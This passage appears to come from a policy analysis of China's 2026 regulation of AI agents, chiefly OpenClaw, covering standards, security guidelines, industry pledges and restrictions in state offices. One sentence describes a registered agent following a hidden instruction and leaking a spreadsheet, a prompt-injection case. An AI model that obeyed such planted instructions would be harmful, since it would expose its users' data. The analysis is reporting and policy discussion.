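The authorities acted first on the parts of the Opinions about connecting agents. On 26 June, seven weeks after the Opinions, China's national standards body announced GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven technical documents. They describe the Agent Interconnection Protocols, a common way for agents from different companies to identify themselves and exchange requests. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the standards body wanted to connect agents that could not work together, make their actions easier to trace and reduce the cost of innovation.

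Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, writes that the documents set out a unified identity system and cover matters such as identity codes and the tools agents use. Suppose a factory's purchasing agent requests a price from a supplier's agent. With an identity code, the supplier could check which company sent the request, and both sides could trace it later if an order went wrong. This would help against impostors, but it would do little to stop a clerk's properly registered agent from following a hidden instruction and leaking a spreadsheet, because the agent's identity was never in doubt.

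The standard is also voluntary. In China's numbering system, "GB" alone marks a mandatory national standard, "GB/T" a recommended one, and "GB/Z" technical guidance. The Opinions support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but do not list finance or government.

In early July, the standards committee TC260 released security guidelines for companies that use AI agents, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines cover assessment, preparation, deployment, use and suspension, and call for a security assessment before a company uses an agent. TC260 had published a draft guide on OpenClaw in March, but it is unclear whether the July guidelines are its final version or a separate document. The committee had also set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March and made agent safety one of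 its priorities for the year. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from the same committee on the risks of autonomous agents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | May 2026 Opinions | CAC, planning agency and MIIT | Policy guidance |
| 26 June | GB/Z 185-2026, on connecting agents | National standards body | Voluntary technical guidance |
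| Early July | Security guidelines for companies using agents | TC260 | Guidelines from a standards committee |
| July | Pact on agents and personal data | China Internet Association | Voluntary pledge |
| 15 July | Measures on humanlike AI services | CAC | Binding, but exclude workplace assistants |
| 14 September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Chinese government | Principles |
| 4 November | Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development | 20 organisations led by CAICT | Voluntary pledge |

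Two groups made industry pledges of the kind the Opinions encourage, one in July and one in November. Baidu joined the July pact, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi joined the November convention, which was announced at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, ranging from stronger security and user protection to faster adoption of agents in manufacturing. The companies therefore promised both to restrain agents and to expand their use, much as the authorities had asked in May.

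The central government continued to combine the two aims. In September it issued a third version of its AI safety framework, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses how it treats agents. *China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) contrasts China's preference for technical controls on agents with the American debate about slowing down AI development. Stricter rules may still come. On 29 June a State Council meeting chaired by the premier, Li Qiang, called for better systems for testing and certifying AI. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concludes that Beijing was preparing to require checks before companies release models. This conclusion goes further than the quoted words of the meeting, which concerned AI in general.

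No document in the table sets a binding rule on OpenClaw for state offices, and no enforcement action against an office or company for using it is known. The security guidelines arrived more than three months after downloads had peaked. Schaefer was right that adoption was faster than rule-making. The guidelines can still be useful for the agents that replaced OpenClaw, so the delay mattered less than it would have if people had lost interest in agents altogether.

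The districts' behaviour fits the third explanation better. They announced OpenClaw packages in a hurry, then mostly moved on to programmes that named other tools or none. Cheng and Xu could reply that local governments are supposed to experiment this way, dropping what fails and keeping what is useful. But an experiment requires comparing results, and neither the districts nor the central authorities have published figures on what the OpenClaw schemes achieved.

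### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Beijing moved faster to impose binding rules on companies after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 than it has with OpenClaw. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other central bodies issued interim measures regulating both the generative AI industry and the content it produced. In March 2026 Alfred Wu, of the National University of Singapore, told Domino Theory that he expected a regulation of the same rank for agents like OpenClaw at some point. By early December, a year after OpenClaw's release, no such regulation was known.

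Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society argues, plausibly, that the pace is slower because the central government has put more weight on innovation over the past three years and wants to wait until a technology has settled before regulating it. He adds that regulators concentrate on large companies because start-ups matter less and find compliance more burdensome. The November convention fits this, since the companies it names are among China's largest. But this approach works poorly for the original OpenClaw, which an employee can install without dealing with any large company.

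The districts' enthusiasm most closely resembles the rush to DeepSeek's model in 2025, when local governments used it to draft documents, analyse data and answer questions from the public. The official who spoke to Nikkei Asia said that her government had "frantically" promoted DeepSeek, but that a year later staff mostly used ByteDance's Doubao because it suited their daily work better. Several districts later followed the same pattern with OpenClaw, taking it up while it was fashionable and then switching to a more practical tool.

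After the DeepSeek rush, the CAC published rules for how government offices should use large models. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* describes them as encouraging offices at every level to use AI for paperwork and forecasting, while warning them not to adopt models indiscriminately. The CAC urged lower-level governments to use the same systems as the governments above them, which would keep individual districts from building their own. Futian's agent fits that advice only if the district built it on something Shenzhen's city government already used or had approved.

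This precedent shows that the CAC can regulate AI in state offices openly, without banning it or leaving the details to internal memos. The secrecy of the March notices is therefore a little odd. The simplest explanation is urgency, since public guidelines take months to write, compared with a day for a memo. But nine months later, no equivalent guidelines for agents in state offices were known.

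### What would settle the matter

Published rules for agents in government offices would be the most useful evidence. If the CAC told offices to block private installations and approve supervised systems, the notices and Futian's project would look like two parts of one policy. If it gave offices no common approach, the differences between offices would look more like improvisation. A list of the sensitive sectors under item 11 would also help by showing whether a state bank must treat an email assistant as office software or as a financial system.

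Such rules could have been an afterthought, so they would not show what officials intended in March. Showing that would require the notices themselves, with their dates and senders. It is not known whether the notices went out before or after Longgang published its draft. If a central authority sent them after seeing the draft and left it alone, that would support the division of labour explanation. If the authority did not know about the draft, poor coordination would be the better explanation.

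Longgang's government could answer part of this question by explaining which comments on the OpenClaw draft it accepted and which it refused, as it did when it revised its general AI subsidies. This would show whether the CAC, the MIIT or their local offices commented on the draft, and whether anyone asked for security conditions.

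## Whether the target was AI agents or foreign software

OpenClaw came from abroad and had access to almost everything its user could open, so the notices of March 2026 fit two explanations. One is that Chinese officials would have restricted any agent with such broad permissions. The other is that it mattered just as much that OpenClaw was foreign, that its creator had joined OpenAI a few weeks earlier, and that people could connect it to foreign models. For a clerk at a state bank, Tencent's version might have been an acceptable replacement if the problem was OpenClaw's foreign ties, but it was no safer a choice than the original if the problem was permissions.

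### Who holds each explanation

The reported reason favours the view that the restrictions targeted AI agents rather than foreign software. Bloomberg's sources, in the report carried by The Star, said only that the notices cited security. The Online Citizen named the program's broad access to data and its ability to communicate externally. But neither outlet reported that China would have treated a Chinese agent with the same permissions the same way, so that is an inference, and "security" could also include dependence on foreign technology.

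*Raising a Lobster* (Kalyani, 2026) comes closest to arguing that the restrictions targeted foreign software. Kalyani, a policy fellow at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, writes that China neither created nor controls OpenClaw, and that Beijing's "deeper concern" is that the program could breach China's data localisation laws by sending data to foreign servers beyond the Party's reach. Kalyani cites no official for this and does not link it to the notices. The idea that Steinberger's job at OpenAI influenced the notices rests only on the dates, and nobody is known to have argued it in print.

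Some foreign elements of OpenClaw are riskier than others. Anyone can read the code, so a Chinese company can search it for hidden functions, although it does not control what the project adds in the next update. Employing Steinberger does not by itself give OpenAI access to users' files. The best reason for an official to worry about OpenClaw's foreign connections is that a user can choose a foreign model, which then receives the user's files.

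Price also gave Chinese users a strong reason to choose a Chinese model, particularly if they were paying for their own tokens. Caixin Global reported that two tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with an overseas one, more than sixty times as much. But a manager cannot easily tell which model an employee has connected, so a ban on the program is simpler to enforce than a rule about which models it can use.

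### The evidence from March

The published warnings focus on permissions, settings and add-ons. Tom's Hardware reported that the MIIT's NVDB platform told users to run the latest official version, which came from the foreign project, and to avoid third-party mirrors. If OpenClaw's origin had been the main worry, the platform would more likely have recommended the versions from Tencent or Alibaba. The Ministry of State Security, which had the most reason to raise foreign control, also focused on permissions and isolation. However, these documents were written for the general public, and the senders of the notices could have had other reasons they kept private.

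The choice of program also favours the first explanation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was popular with Chinese developers and came directly from an American company. Officials targeting foreign AI would have had good reason to include it, but the known accounts of the March notices name only OpenClaw. However, few bank clerks write software, so their managers may have seen no need to mention a coding tool.

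Some state universities, including Wuhan University of Science and Technology, allowed the original OpenClaw under conditions, so its foreign origin did not rule it out there. Universities generally hold less sensitive data than ministries, so this is only moderate evidence of what a ministry would have done.

Governments outside the mainland had similar worries. Singapore advised keeping the open-source version off main work devices with sensitive data. It was not trying to replace American software, so its advice shows that a government could want such limits for security reasons alone. Hong Kong's instruction to its departments is weaker evidence, because Hong Kong is part of China and its officials may have been following Beijing's lead.

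The best evidence from March that the restrictions targeted foreign software is the Wuxi high-tech zone's rule that OpenClaw be certified as compatible with domestic technology. The zone justified the rule by supply-chain risk, so its officials evidently connected OpenClaw with the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. But they chose to certify the program and then pay companies to use it. The rule also came from one development zone, which had no authority over banks or ministries.

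### Claude Code in July 2026

The second explanation gained support in July, when a Chinese authority and one of the country's largest companies both acted against Claude Code. Anthropic had already been restricting Chinese access to its services. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to any business majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including operations abroad. Anthropic said that foreign subsidiaries could be used to obtain its technology and further military applications. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that people in China could still reach its products through VPNs and third-party proxies.

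Anthropic had put hidden code in Claude Code to detect such users. Security researchers found it around the start of July and posted their findings on Reddit and GitHub. People familiar with the matter told the *South China Morning Post* that the code could secretly track whether a user was in China or affiliated with a Chinese AI lab.

Anthropic confirmed the tracking that week. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described it as an experiment launched in March to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been planning to remove the feature for a while.

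Alibaba banned Claude Code before any Chinese authority is known to have warned about it. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes an internal notice of 2 July, in which the company said it had added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software because of "back-door risks". Staff could not use it in the office from 10 July, and Alibaba directed them to its own coding tool, Qoder. The *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, had seen the notice.

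Alibaba had other reasons to be annoyed with Anthropic, which had accused it in June of trying to copy its models. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* quotes Guo Tao, an AI expert, as saying that Alibaba used to encourage staff to use both domestic and foreign tools. In Guo's account, the company changed its mind after that accusation and after Anthropic began identifying and suspending Chinese users, because it feared its research data could leak or be traced. Alibaba also stood to gain if programmers at Alibaba and other companies moved to Qoder.

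On 8 July the NVDB issued its own warning. According to Li and Chen of Reuters, it described a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send a user's location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent. The NVDB told organisations to check their systems immediately and either uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade to a release without the monitoring code. It also advised them to tighten controls on development tools' internet access.

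Anthropic responded the same day, saying that users in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). This was consistent with its published policy but did not address the complaint about consent.

Some coverage made the official warning sound broader than it was. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) opens by reporting that China had told companies to "drop" Claude Code, although it also mentions the option to upgrade. The article describes a parallel in the US, where two House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models and had written to the coding company Cursor and to Airbnb.

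*The Epoch Times* reported that a state enterprise in Shandong province had ordered its staff to switch to domestic tools. The order would be more relevant to the March notices than Alibaba's ban, since Alibaba is a private company. But the newspaper was founded by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and is strongly hostile to the Communist Party. No other outlet is known to have confirmed the order, so the report is weak evidence.

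### What July reveals about March

Users who took the upgrade option could keep running an American program on an American company's models, which suggests that the NVDB did not object to Claude Code simply because it was American. The platform objected to particular versions with a particular feature, much as it had objected in March to old releases and careless settings of OpenClaw.

On the other hand, Anthropic, an American company, had written that feature to find Chinese users because it wanted to keep China out. A weak default setting can appear in software from any country, but in a case like this the maker's nationality is part of the security risk, so an official doesn't need to decide whether the real objection is to security or nationality. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) quotes Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, who expected more Chinese companies to abandon foreign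 AI tools because of both growing security concerns and the country's "strategic imperative" of technological self-reliance.

It is harder to attribute the March restrictions to this attitude. The researchers found the hidden code almost four months after the notices went out, so the discovery cannot have influenced them. No one is known to have found anything similar in OpenClaw, whose code is open to inspection. Guo's account of Alibaba also suggests that attitudes to foreign tools hardened during the year, at least in that company.

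Caixin Global reported that in February, the month before the restrictions, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using Claude to generate more than 16 million outputs for training their own models. A cautious official could have concluded that American AI companies and Chinese users were heading for a conflict, and that a state office should not depend on a service that might cut it off. This is a plausible motive, but no source attributes it to those who sent the notices.

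The NVDB's bluntness in July is indirect evidence for the first explanation. It publicly named an American company and accused it of installing a back door, so diplomatic caution probably would not have stopped it from raising any similar complaint it had in March about OpenClaw's links to OpenAI.

### Chinese-made versions in state offices

The most direct test is how state offices treated agents made in China, since a rule aimed only at foreign software would not cover them. The notices that asked staff to seek approval suggest that managers may instead have mainly wanted to stop employees from installing agents on their own. The table shows how each rule would apply to four cases.

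| Agent on an office computer | If agents were the target | If foreign software was the target | If unapproved installation was the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OpenClaw with an American model | Barred | Barred | Barred without approval |
| Original OpenClaw with a Chinese model | Barred | Barred, unless officials cared only about the model | Barred without approval |
| Tencent's WorkBuddy, installed by an employee | Barred | Probably allowed | Barred without approval |
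| Chinese-made agent, set up by the office | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the last case has a reasonably clear answer. Central policy already favoured agents in government before OpenClaw became popular. CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告* ("Research report on government AI agents"), published in December 2025, notes that the State Council's AI Plus document and the national guidelines on large models in government both encouraged offices to explore agents. The report describes three usual ways of deploying them, none of which is an employee downloading one from the internet: standard software platforms, connections to existing programs, and custom-built systems.

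Futian's agent for civil servants went into service on the weekend of 7-8 March, around the time the notices were arriving elsewhere. Accounts of its origin conflict. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) describes the system as equipped with OpenClaw, and four days later the newspaper called its core, DinTal Claw, a localised version of OpenClaw. But EyeShenzhen (2026) reports that a Shenzhen company developed the core architecture independently.

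The supplier's chief scientist, Xiao Yanghua, told China Daily that the architecture had been on GitHub since mid-January, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. The company could still have either written its own framework and added OpenClaw later, or adapted the existing code from the start. Both descriptions helped the supplier, because the OpenClaw name attracted attention in March and "independently developed" reassured customers worried about foreign software.

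If DinTal Claw contains OpenClaw's code, the Futian district government was running software of foreign origin while other state bodies were restricting it. If it does not, Futian's use of it is evidence only that officials accepted a Chinese agent. Either way, a government office was using an agent that could download and review documents, so there was no general rule against agents in government.

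The agents that Agricultural Bank of China and Postal Savings Bank of China introduced for their own staff are similar evidence. In August, the *People's Daily* article *从“会聊天”到“能办事”，政务AI迈出关键一步* (2026) ("Government AI moves from chatting to getting things done") reported that Guangdong, Futian's province, had released Wanqing, an AI toolkit for public employees. Its promoters say it can understand government work, carry out tasks and collaborate. It is unclear whether any of its code comes from OpenClaw.

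These agents were all made or adapted in China, which is consistent with officials wanting to avoid foreign software. But the offices or their superiors had also chosen and approved them, which is consistent with officials wanting to stop private installations. The second explanation is slightly more likely because some universities allowed the original OpenClaw with approval or precautions.

How state offices treated employees' private copies of Tencent's WorkBuddy would better show whether the target was AI agents or foreign software. But no state office is known to have publicly barred or allowed a commercial Chinese version of OpenClaw by early December 2026. If the "related apps" that staff had to report included such versions, state bodies were treating Tencent's product as a security problem too, and its Chinese origin had not exempted it from checks.

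Official media have not treated OpenClaw's foreign origin as a reason for suspicion. On 28 November, Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) credited the program with bringing AI agents to public attention. One of its examples is a Nanjing factory owned by the telecoms company ZTE, where more than 80 agents help decide which materials go to the production line and when. The experts Xinhua consulted raised questions about financial returns and jobs.
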